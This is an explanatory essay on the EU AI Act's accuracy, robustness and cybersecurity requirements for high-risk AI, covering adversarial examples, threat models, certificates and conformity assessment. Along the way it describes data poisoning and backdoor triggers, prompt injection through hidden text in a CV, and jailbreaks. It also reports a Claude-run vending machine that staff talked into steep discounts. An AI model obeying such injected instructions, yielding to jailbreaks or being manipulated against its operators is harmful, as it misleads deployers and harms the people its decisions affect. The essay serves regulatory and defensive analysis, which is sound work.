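# Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI: what adversarial robustness can and cannot guarantee

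## High-risk AI, the attacks on it, and three kinds of evidence about resistance

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It regulates AI systems according to their risk, banning a few uses such as social scoring, setting detailed requirements for a larger group of high-risk systems, and placing light duties or none on the rest. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Part of that duty concerns deliberate attack, and there the law depends on adversarial machine learning, the branch of computer science that studies how people can manipulate systems that learn from data and how to prevent it.

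Lawyers and computer scientists use the word "robustness" differently. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the Act covers accidental problems under robustness, such as a hospital's new X-ray machine producing images unlike those the model was trained on, and deliberate attacks under cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to deliberate attacks "adversarial robustness". Terms such as "robustness certificate" follow the researchers' usage, so they relate mostly to the Act's cybersecurity requirement.

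### What makes a system high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants is therefore high-risk, as is software that scores a person's creditworthiness. The Act exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, which presumably includes putting applications in order of arrival. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and a program that ranks candidates on their merits almost inevitably profiles them.

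Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that EU safety law already covers. Annex I lists these laws, including the one on medical devices. Software that looks for tumours in scans is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess that product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) stress that only some of the AI in regulated products meets both conditions. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) tightened the definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A feature that only makes a scanner more convenient to operate does not count, unless its failure would create such a danger.

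The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I.

### How EU product law works

Standards matter this much because the Act uses the same method as the rules for toys, lifts and other goods. The law states requirements in general terms, with few numbers. Experts from industry, academia and civil society then write technical standards that specify what an engineer should measure, which test to use and what level is required. The European Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to draft the standards for the AI Act. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

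The duty to comply falls on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A provider who follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must accept that the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can prove otherwise. A conformity assessment establishes whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Depending on the system, the provider carries it out alone or brings in an outside assessor, called a notified body.

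The AI Act allows a high-risk system to carry some risk. Article 9, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, requires the provider to reduce the residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures, to an acceptable level. It also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to decide in advance what to measure and what result is good enough. For ordinary errors this is familiar work, because the provider can collect typical inputs and count the mistakes. Doing the same for attacks is much harder, because an attacker does not send typical inputs.

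### Where attacks enter a model's life

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) catalogues attacks on machine learning and distinguishes those made while a model is being trained from those made once it is in use.

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Spammers do this when they open mail accounts and report their own junk as legitimate to a filter that learns from those reports. Researchers demonstrated poisoning of spam classifiers as early as 2008. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the model itself, which is a risk for any clinic or bank that builds on a supplier's ready-made model. Either method can plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A CV-ranking model with a backdoor might judge applicants sensibly but put anyone whose CV contains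 one odd phrase at the top. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this, since no test CV would contain the phrase.

An evasion attack changes a model's input without changing the model itself. For example, a sender might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a spam filter. The altered message is called an adversarial example. Researchers have also used physical objects for evasion, misleading face recognition with printed spectacle frames and making a classifier misread road signs by sticking black and white patches on them.

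Language models are open to two more attacks. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent, as when a user gets forbidden advice from a chatbot by presenting the request as a scene in a play. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the model follows them. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening model to recommend them. The user carries out a jailbreak but is usually the victim of prompt injection, as the recruiter is in this example. The Act names poisoning and adversarial examples but not jailbreaks, which Nolte and colleagues would place under cybersecurity.

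Confidentiality attacks extract what a model's owner wants to keep private, for instance whether a particular patient's record was in the training data.

### How researchers found adversarial examples

Researchers had shown by 2004 that small edits could defeat simple spam filters. The surprise came in 2013 with deep neural networks, then the best image classifiers available. Everyone assumed that a photograph altered too slightly for the eye to notice would keep its label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested the assumption by searching for exceptions. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network $f$ give the wrong answer:

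$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,$$

with every pixel kept within its permitted range. They found a barely visible change of this sort for every network and every image they studied. In the best-known demonstration, a network that had correctly recognised a series of randomly chosen pictures called all of them ostriches after changes averaging about 0.65 per cent of the brightness range.

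When the team fed the altered images to other networks, many of these also failed, including some trained on separate data, which suggests that the problem was not a quirk of a single training run. In the team's experiments with handwritten digits, images made to fool one model caused errors in another between 2 and 87 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. An attacker may therefore be able to prepare an attack on a home-made copy without seeing inside the target.

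Unlike an ordinary coding error, an adversarial example can't be traced to a line of code that departs from the programmer's intention and can be corrected. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples mainly to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. If an attacker shifts each of a hundred thousand pixels very slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the small effects add up and can change the network's output.

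In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered training images imperceptibly so that an existing model would misclassify them, then relabelled each image with the class the model had wrongly assigned. To a human, the new data set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled as cats, for example. Yet a new model trained on it did well on unaltered test images. The imperceptible alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features. These features predict the label well on normal data, but a small deliberate change can make them indicate the wrong label. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns these patterns along with the ones people can see.

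This does not explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite some that use no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular set of model weights. Even these bugs are not coding mistakes, so a provider cannot wait for a patch. Some defences help considerably, but NIST describes an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy, and notes that no one has general proofs of security for widely used machine-learning algorithms. A provider can still find out how much resistance a system has, and against which attackers.

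### The threat model

A threat model describes the attacker a system is meant to resist. It states what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. Without a threat model, nobody can check the claim that a system resists attack.

An attacker may want the system to give a wrong answer, stop working, or reveal private information. An attacker who wants a wrong answer may want a specific one, as a rejected applicant might, or may accept any error, as a saboteur would.

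Attackers' knowledge of a model varies widely. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it because they want to see the worst case. For the same reason, they use adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence under test.

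An attacker may be able to change some of the training data, the model, or only the input. For evasion, researchers define a perturbation set, which contains every changed input they assume the attacker can submit. For a scan, the set might contain every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1 per cent of the brightness range. The set is much harder to define for a CV, because an applicant can reword the whole document. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change in the set, always depends on how the set is defined.

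The attacker's budget covers time, money and the number of attempts. An applicant who may apply once a year has a much smaller budget than a company that can send the same screening software a million trial CVs overnight.

### Three kinds of evidence

Once a provider has fixed a threat model, it can offer three kinds of evidence that its system withstands the attacks in that model.

It can run an attack test, in which testers try to make the model fail and record the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, for a stated set of attempts and a stated way of judging success. If they attack 1,000 scans and change the model's answer on 130, the rate is 13 per cent. If they change none, they have shown that the attacks they tried, with the effort they spent, failed. The test does not show whether a better attack exists, and NIST reports a history of published defences that did well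 against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

A robustness certificate, which is available for some models, is a mathematical proof that no attack in a precisely defined set can change the model's output for a given input. For example, it might prove that altering each pixel of a particular scan by up to 1 per cent cannot change the diagnosis. The proof covers every attack in the set, including those nobody has invented yet, which testing cannot do. Some methods provide the proof with certainty, while others use random sampling and provide it with a stated high probability. The certificate does not cover attacks outside the set, and rotating a scan by a few degrees can easily change its pixels by more than the limit. It also does not show that the model's original output was correct.

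The provider can also make a statistical estimate that bounds how often a given kind of attempt succeeds. If it draws 3,000 attempts at random from a defined source and none succeeds, it can state with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 0.1 per cent, because at a true rate of 0.1 per cent the probability of seeing no successes would be $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5 per cent. The estimate doesn't cover attempts from a different source, especially those of an attacker who searches for a weakness instead of drawing at random. Even at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker who made a million attempts would expect a thousand successes.

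A deliberate search can find far more errors than random trials. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on a small network that reads handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Random noise with a strength of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the images. Changes chosen by their search, with an average strength of only 0.058, caused an error on every image. A provider who had tested with noise alone would have reported that the model was almost perfectly resistant, which would have been true only for noise.

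### Two meanings of "certificate"

A robustness certificate is a mathematical result about one model, one input and one perturbation set, and a computer can generate thousands of them in an afternoon. It differs from a conformity certificate in product law, which an assessment body issues to state that a system meets legal requirements. The body first weighs evidence about the whole system, including its data, documentation, human oversight and security, in light of its intended purpose and the state of the art.

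Appropriate cybersecurity and a robustness certificate do not imply each other. An assessment body can find a tumour detector's cybersecurity appropriate without anyone having proved a theorem about it. A model can also have a robustness certificate for every possible input and be useless. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that always returns the same answer, so no attack can change its output. A CV screener that rejected everyone would be certifiably robust for the same reason.

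Cullen and colleagues also show that adversarial examples can themselves have certificates. If an attacker has already altered a scan so that the model reports no tumour, there may be a valid proof that further small changes will not alter that result. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "certified" leads users to assume a system is secure and to neglect other protections. That risk is surely greater in a legal setting, where readers already have another meaning of "certificate" in mind. A "certificate" in the CV screener's sales brochure, for example, could not be a conformity certificate under the Act, because recruitment is among the Annex III uses for which the Act provides no outside assessment.

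## What Article 15 requires and how much robustness is "appropriate"

The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, has five paragraphs and sets no numerical requirements. The 2026 amendments changed many parts of the AI Act but did not change Article 15. The last paragraph matters most for deliberate attacks, though the earlier ones affect how to read it.

### An appropriate level, kept up consistently

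Article 15(1) requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform "consistently in those respects" throughout their lifecycle. Articles 8 and 9 partly clarify what "appropriate" means, but no provision of the Act clarifies "consistently".

Nolte and colleagues suggest using a measure from machine learning, the variance of a metric over time, which shows how far results stray from their average. Low variance could count as consistent performance, but variance alone isn't enough. If one tumour detector withstands 80 per cent of attacks in every quarterly test and another improves from 80 to 85, 90 and then 95 per cent, the second has the higher variance but is the better product. A detector stuck at 20 per cent would have no variance at all. Since "in those respects" refers back to the appropriate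 level, it makes more sense to read the paragraph as setting a minimum, with variance as a warning that a system may fall below it.

Some variation is only measurement error. If a detector's true accuracy is 90 per cent and the provider tests it on 500 scans, the measured accuracy will be within about 2.6 points of that figure in 95 tests out of 100. A fall from 90 to 88 per cent between two such tests is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

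Consistent security is harder to achieve than consistent accuracy, because a system can become less secure without changing. A model that withstood every known attack in January may fail in June because somebody has published a better attack, so the provider has to keep testing even if it never changes the model.

Nolte and colleagues also ask whether "lifecycle" means the same as "lifetime", a word the Act uses elsewhere, or whether it includes design and development. Other articles support the wider meaning. Article 9 requires risk management throughout the "entire lifecycle" and mentions testing during development. Article 13, on information for users, uses "expected lifetime" in a passage about hardware, maintenance and software updates, which concerns the period when the system is in use.

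### Benchmarks and declared accuracy

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology institutes to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The paragraph mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. Resistance to deliberate attack is covered, if at all, only by the words "any other relevant performance metrics", so a provider would be unwise to delay its attack tests until an official benchmark arrives.

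Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues read this as letting the provider choose the metric. They point out that this choice also affects robustness, which engineers usually measure as the loss of accuracy under attack.

Suppose a detector screens 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a tumour. It finds 9 of the tumours and correctly clears 975 of the 990 healthy patients, so its accuracy is 98.4 per cent. If an attacker then hides every tumour from the detector, accuracy falls only to 97.5 per cent, because most of the patients are healthy. A provider who reported that figure could describe the system as barely affected, even though the share of tumours found, which is what patients care about, has fallen from 90 per cent to zero. Nolte and colleagues call the deliberate choice of a flattering metric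 "robustness hacking" and want standards and guidelines on how providers should choose metrics.

Article 13 goes further than paragraph 3 by requiring the instructions to give the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and validated and "which can be expected". They must also describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level, and any foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. This information goes to the deployer, meaning the hospital or employer that uses the system, but Article 13 doesn't entitle the patient or job applicant to see it.

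The phrase "which can be expected" suits ordinary errors, because a hospital with similar patients can expect similar accuracy. Accuracy under attack, however, also depends on the attacker. Stating only that the detector resists 95 per cent of attacks would hardly meet Article 13's requirement for complete and clear information, since the hospital could not tell how long the testers had spent attacking each scan.

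### Faults and feedback loops

Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside the system or in its surroundings. Examples include a hospital changing its X-ray machine, or a nurse entering a weight in pounds where the software expects kilograms. The provider must take "technical and organisational measures", and may use backups or fail-safe plans. For example, a detector might send any image in an unfamiliar format straight to a radiologist.

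Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn after they go on sale to eliminate biased feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. In credit scoring, for example, a model's early mistakes affect its later training data. The lender sees repayments only from people to whom it lent money, so the records can't show that some of the people the model rejected would have repaid.

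Models that do not keep learning can also cause feedback loops. If job applicants work out which features raise their scores in a fixed CV screener, they will rewrite their CVs to include them, and the screener will then process CVs unlike those in its training data. The special rule does not cover this case. Nolte and colleagues argue that paragraph 1 still does, because the change can reduce accuracy. They are surely right, since paragraph 1 makes no exception for fixed models.

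### Accidents and attacks

Paragraph 5 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The Act's split between robustness and cybersecurity is based on the difference between these attacks and the accidents covered in paragraph 4.

Nolte and colleagues find support for this in the drafting history. In 2019 a Commission expert group published ethics guidelines that treated resilience to attack as part of "technical robustness" and did not mention cybersecurity. A 2020 Commission white paper kept attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission moved them to cybersecurity only in its first draft of the Act, in 2021. Recital 27, part of the Act's non-binding introduction, still describes resistance to attempts to alter a system as technical robustness.

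The European Union's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 includes accidents as well as attacks in its definition of a cyber threat. The AI Act still accepts certificates under that law as evidence of cybersecurity, to the extent that they cover the requirements of Article 15.

The division between paragraphs 4 and 5 depends on intention, which a model cannot detect. If a CV template contains a line of invisible white text that happens to raise candidates' rankings in a screener, an applicant who uses the template innocently triggers a fault under paragraph 4, while one who types the same line on purpose carries out an attack under paragraph 5. The two files could be identical, and the same fix would deal with both. The distinction still has consequences, because a rule that the European Union added in 2026 treats some systems that satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act, its law on the security of digital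 products, as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but the rule does not extend to robustness.

### The list of AI-specific attacks

Where appropriate, the provider's technical solutions must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws".

Nolte and colleagues describe these as attacks that providers must address. The binding text is a little softer, because "where appropriate" applies to the whole list. A provider that trained a model once, on an archive closed to outsiders, may need to do less about data poisoning than one that retrains every week on documents from the public. But a robust model alone does not cover all five verbs. A low attack success rate is evidence of prevention, but a hospital cannot infer from it whether anyone would notice a successful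 attack or how quickly the provider could restore a clean version.

The Act also defines model poisoning more narrowly than many researchers do, as manipulating pre-trained components that the provider uses in training. Swapping the finished model on a hospital's server would fall outside that definition, but the paragraph's general duty to resist tampering would still cover it.

To decide which weaknesses are AI-specific, Nolte and colleagues propose imagining that the AI model is replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it was AI-specific. A stolen administrator's password would still work, so it is an ordinary system vulnerability. Hidden text in a CV can fall into either category. A hidden instruction to recommend the candidate has no effect on a program that only counts keywords, so that weakness is AI-specific. Hidden keywords would fool both the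 AI model and the keyword counter, so that weakness is not AI-specific. A provider would do better to remove the hidden text before classifying the weakness.

"Model flaws" does not fit the rest of the list, because a flaw is not an attack. In software, "flaw" usually means a programmer's error, which the listed attacks do not depend on. Nolte and colleagues therefore read the phrase as any flaw that allows someone to exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. This reading is close to circular, because a vulnerability is already a weakness that someone can exploit. It is still useful in practice, because it makes the phrase a catch-all that can cover prompt injection and other techniques the list does not name.

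Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as having two people approve each change to the training data. Nolte and colleagues contrast this with the EU's data protection and network security laws, which require both kinds of measure for security, and they leave open whether providers must take organisational measures against attacks. Article 9 fills much of the gap by requiring providers to run a documented risk management process and, where appropriate, to arrange training for deployers, with no exception for risks from attackers.

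### Systems and models

Most research on adversarial robustness concerns models, but Article 15 regulates systems, which also contain sensors, databases, user interfaces and the software that prepares inputs and checks outputs. Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must assess each component separately and then combine the results. The text of Article 15 only loosely supports the requirement for separate assessments. It lists attacks on training data, pre-trained components and inputs, but does not prescribe a separate assessment for each.

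Test results for separate components are difficult to combine. Suppose a filter stops 90 per cent of manipulated CVs, and 20 per cent of manipulated CVs would fool the screening model behind it. If the two failures are independent, 2 per cent of the attacks succeed. If every CV that gets past the filter also fools the model, 10 per cent succeed. An attacker will look for CVs that do both, so the provider has to attack the whole system to find out how many attacks succeed.

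So a compliant system can contain a fragile model. For example, a tumour detector might be easy to fool with altered pixels, but the system might accept only images digitally signed by the hospital's own scanner. A system with a robust model can also be insecure if its training folder is open to anyone on the network.

### Whether faults demand more than attacks

Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the standard for robustness is slightly higher than the one for cybersecurity. They consider the difference sensible because a provider controls most causes of malfunction but has little control over attackers.

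The wording could also be read the opposite way. "As resilient as possible" requires the provider's best effort, so a system that remained weak after that effort would comply, whereas "resilient" alone could require the provider to achieve resilience regardless of effort. The next sentence in paragraph 5 makes such an absolute reading unlikely, because it requires security solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks.

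Article 9 narrows the gap further by requiring providers to reduce the risks they have identified "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development, whatever the cause. An attack that hides tumours endangers patients just as a faulty cable does. If a provider ignored a cheap and effective defence, the absence of "as possible" in paragraph 5 would do little to excuse it. The wording may matter when a measure is expensive and its benefit small. In that case, Nolte and colleagues' reading would give a provider somewhat more room to refuse a defence against attack than a backup against breakdown.

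### How the appropriate level is set

The European Commission's *Article 8* page lists three factors that bear on every requirement for high-risk systems: the system's intended purpose, the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and the provider's risk management system. A commentary on cdbf.ch, a Swiss banking law site, treats these factors as principles for interpreting the other articles.

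Intended purpose matters because the same weakness can cause very different harm in different uses. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Suppose a CV screener and a tumour detector each face 1,000 attacks a year, and 5 per cent succeed. The screener would give 50 undeserved places on shortlists, many of which a recruiter would correct at interview, while the detector could miss 50 tumours. A provider might be able to defend that rate for the screener, but it is hard to see how one could for the detector unless a radiologist read every scan independently.

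The state of the art limits what the law can require. Nobody has a general proof of security for widely used machine-learning methods, so the standard cannot be complete resistance to attack. Nolte and colleagues reach the same conclusion because attackers adapt to each defence. The words "generally acknowledged" probably exclude a technique that appeared in a single paper last month until the field has tested and adopted it, so a level of robustness that is appropriate in 2028 may be too low in 2031.

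Under Article 9, the provider identifies known and foreseeable risks, estimates them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and revises the estimates with data from systems already in use. It reduces what it can through design, adds controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and informs deployers. The residual risk from each hazard and from the system as a whole must be acceptable. The article does not specify who judges whether it is. In practice the provider judges first, and any outside assessor or authority can disagree later.

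Reducing one risk can increase another, so Article 9 calls for an appropriate balance between the requirements. Defences against manipulated images often reduce accuracy on normal ones. If a hospital's scans include 1,000 real tumours a year and a defence lowers the detection rate by two percentage points, doctors relying on the system will miss 20 more tumours a year, even if nobody attacks it. The provider has to weigh that nearly certain loss against an attack that may never happen.

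*Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects these ideas with an older principle of safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a provider can stop when reducing the risk further would cost far more than it was worth. The principle fits the Act imperfectly, because "technically feasible" does not mention cost, and a strict authority could insist on a feasible but very expensive defence. But Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate, which leaves room to argue that a defence's cost is out of proportion to its benefit.

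None of this produces a numerical threshold, so the provider sets its own before testing unless a standard supplies one. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) broke Articles 9 to 15 down into 87 separate requirements, which four raters classified. Only a minority directly addressed a source of risk specific to AI, and most concerned processes and documents. The raters were engineers and AI researchers, and lawyers might have classified some requirements differently. Still, the result is consistent with Article 15, which leaves the level of robustness open while other articles regulate how the provider arrives at it.

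### What "high" robustness could mean

The Act does not require "high" adversarial robustness. A supplier that promises it could mean few failures, attacks that require substantial resources, or high confidence in the robustness estimate. A system can have any one of these without the others.

Few failures means a low attack success rate, which is worth little until one knows how hard the testers tried.

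Fooling a detector can take a lot of effort even when every attack eventually succeeds. Suppose testers can fool the detector on every scan, but need 20,000 queries each time. If the provider limits each account to 50 queries a day, one account needs 400 days per scan, and few attackers would bother. Someone with 400 accounts could do it in a day. The protection comes from the system's query limit and its checks on who can open an account, so a test of the model alone would not measure it.

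High confidence concerns how well the provider knows the success rate. Even if ten failed attacks are a fair random sample of the attacks in question, they are compatible at 95 per cent confidence with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. If 300 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the rate is between about 27 and 33 per cent, and the provider knows with high confidence that its system is weak.

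When a provider applies Articles 9 and 15, an attack's success rate bears on the probability of harm. The resources an attack requires are among the "relevant circumstances" in Article 15(5), because they affect who is likely to attack. Statistical confidence determines whether a test can support the provider's own threshold. Ten attempts are too few to support a threshold of 1 per cent, even if they all fail.

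### Is a user who jailbreaks a system an "unauthorised third party"?

Paragraph 5 protects against unauthorised third parties, but the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is often a user with a valid account. Nolte and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a cybersecurity matter because jailbreaks exploit vulnerabilities to get round safety constraints. At one point they describe the paragraph as aimed at "malicious" third parties, but the word in the binding text is "unauthorised", which makes it harder to tell whether the paragraph covers a user with a valid account.

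On a narrow reading, a user with permission to use the system is not unauthorised, and may not be a third party either. Jailbreaking is then misuse, which Article 9 covers separately. The amending regulation of 2026 gives this reading some support. In explaining a new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, the European Union treats circumventing safeguards as foreseeable misuse. But that explanation concerns only the new ban and the ban on child sexual abuse material, and does not interpret Article 15.

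On a broad reading, whether someone is authorised depends on what they are doing. A bank clerk with a valid login is not authorised to open every account, and a user who may ask a system questions is not authorised to disable its safeguards. The paragraph's list supports this reading because it includes adversarial examples, which can come from people who are allowed to submit inputs, such as spammers sending email or applicants submitting CVs. If that permission made them authorised, the paragraph would not cover most adversarial examples.

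The words "third party" are still a problem for the broad reading. If the two main parties are the provider and the deployer, a member of the public who jailbreaks a benefits agency's assistant is a third party, but the agency's own caseworker probably is not. The same jailbreak would then be a cybersecurity matter when a member of the public does it but misuse when the caseworker does. A job applicant who hides instructions in a CV is an outsider and fits paragraph 5 much better.

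Such manipulation can be ordinary. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. A vending machine is not high-risk, but its customers were the people it was meant to serve, so it would be a stretch to call them unauthorised third parties. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act devotes relatively little attention to malicious misuse of AI agents.

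A provider must deal with jailbreaks whether or not they count as attacks under Article 15(5), because Article 9 requires it to evaluate foreseeable misuse and reduce the risk. If they do count, the provider also needs measures to detect and resolve them where appropriate, and must include resistance to them in the level of cybersecurity it discloses. It seems better to treat jailbreaks by outside users as attacks under Article 15(5), but Article 9 is the safer basis for covering jailbreaks by a deployer's own staff.

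### General-purpose models

Article 55 imposes separate duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, providers must conduct and document adversarial testing, which Article 15 never mentions by name. Article 55 also requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, and its explanatory recital lists circumvention of safety measures as a threat, so it covers jailbreaks more clearly than Article 15 does. Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" is a lower standard than "appropriate", but note that the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions use a single word for both. They find no equivalent of Article 15(4) for these models, and so no explicit duty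 to make them resilient to accidental faults. If a CV screener contains such a model, both articles apply, but tests of the general model will not show how the finished screener handles a manipulated CV.

### When the duty applies

Parliament adopted its position on Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 on 16 June 2026, and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. Providers of Annex III systems gained 16 months to meet Article 15, until 2 December 2027, and providers of Annex I products gained a year, until 2 August 2028.

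The duty may differ for some products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit certain requirements, including Article 15's, because other product law already gives equivalent protection. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must add corresponding AI requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a detector before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption could discourage security work on older products, because a provider that redesigned its detector to resist a new attack might then have to meet all the high-risk requirements.

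## How compliance is to be shown: standards, self-assessment and outside certification

Articles 9 and 15 leave the provider to set its own level of robustness, and for most Annex III uses the provider also decides whether its system has reached that level. Article 43 sets a conformity assessment procedure for each kind of high-risk system and requires assessment by an outside body for only some of them.

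### When the provider assesses itself

The provider of a CV screener or a credit-scoring model follows Annex VI of the Act, a procedure called internal control, which does not require anyone outside the company to attack the model or read the results. The provider verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets Article 17. It then examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the high-risk requirements, and checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

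Evidence about attacks belongs in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires the provider to describe its tests, its metrics for accuracy and robustness, and its cybersecurity measures, and to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If testers manipulate 500 CVs and a CV-screening system wrongly shortlists 40 of them, the file should give the attack's 8 per cent success rate, explain how the testers altered the CVs, and state the threshold the provider set beforehand.

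Once satisfied that the system complies, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark used on toys and electrical goods, and registers the system in an EU database. The provider must keep the file for ten years, and a market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, can demand to see it. Nobody independent of the provider might read a screener's attack tests until after something has gone wrong.

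### When an outside body takes part

Biometric systems, such as software that identifies people by their faces, are the only Annex III systems that may need a notified body. Their provider can choose self-assessment if it has applied harmonised standards to show that the system meets the high-risk requirements. It can also do so if it has applied common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing. A provider that has applied neither, or only part of a standard, must go to a notified body.

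Until the missing standards appear, then, every biometric provider needs outside assessment. Publishing the standards will reduce the scrutiny these systems must undergo, so a lax standard would both set weak requirements and let providers judge for themselves whether they had met them.

Manufacturers of Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. The notified body that examines a tumour detector as a medical device also examines its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Some product laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. The European Union's 2026 amendments kept that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only for manufacturers that have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.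 Manufacturers therefore cannot use the option unless a standard or common specification covers robustness. If a system falls under both annexes, the procedure in the product law applies.

The amendments also try to prevent a shortage of qualified assessors. Notified bodies already approved under product law may assess AI systems if they meet conditions on independence and competence, but they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. New codes will record which types of AI each body is competent to assess. These codes matter for robustness testing because a body with decades of experience in X-ray equipment may never have run an adaptive attack. The Commission is responsible for the outside assessment of some systems that its AI Office supervises, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

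### What a notified body can examine

Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. It can inspect the provider's training and testing data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it can require more evidence or run its own tests.

A notified body can obtain the trained model and its parameters only when it needs them to assess compliance, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. White-box attacks, which show the worst case, require those parameters. Suppose a notified body attacks a detector through its normal interface and succeeds on 6 per cent of scans, while someone with the parameters could succeed on 70 per cent. The body could not tell from its own result that this gap existed. It could request access on the ground that black-box tests can never reveal the worst case,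 which seems a sound reason. If it does not request access, the provider's own white-box tests become the most important evidence in the file.

A conformity certificate lasts up to four years for an Annex III system and up to five for an Annex I product. The notified body must assess changes to the system that could affect compliance, but a newly published attack does not change the system. The body must suspend or withdraw the certificate if it finds that the system no longer complies, but it may not find this out unless someone tells it about the attack. Since the 2026 amendments, the body's periodic audits of the quality management system also apply to Annex I products. These audits could at least check whether the provider keeps track of new attacks.

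### The standards available so far

A standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025.

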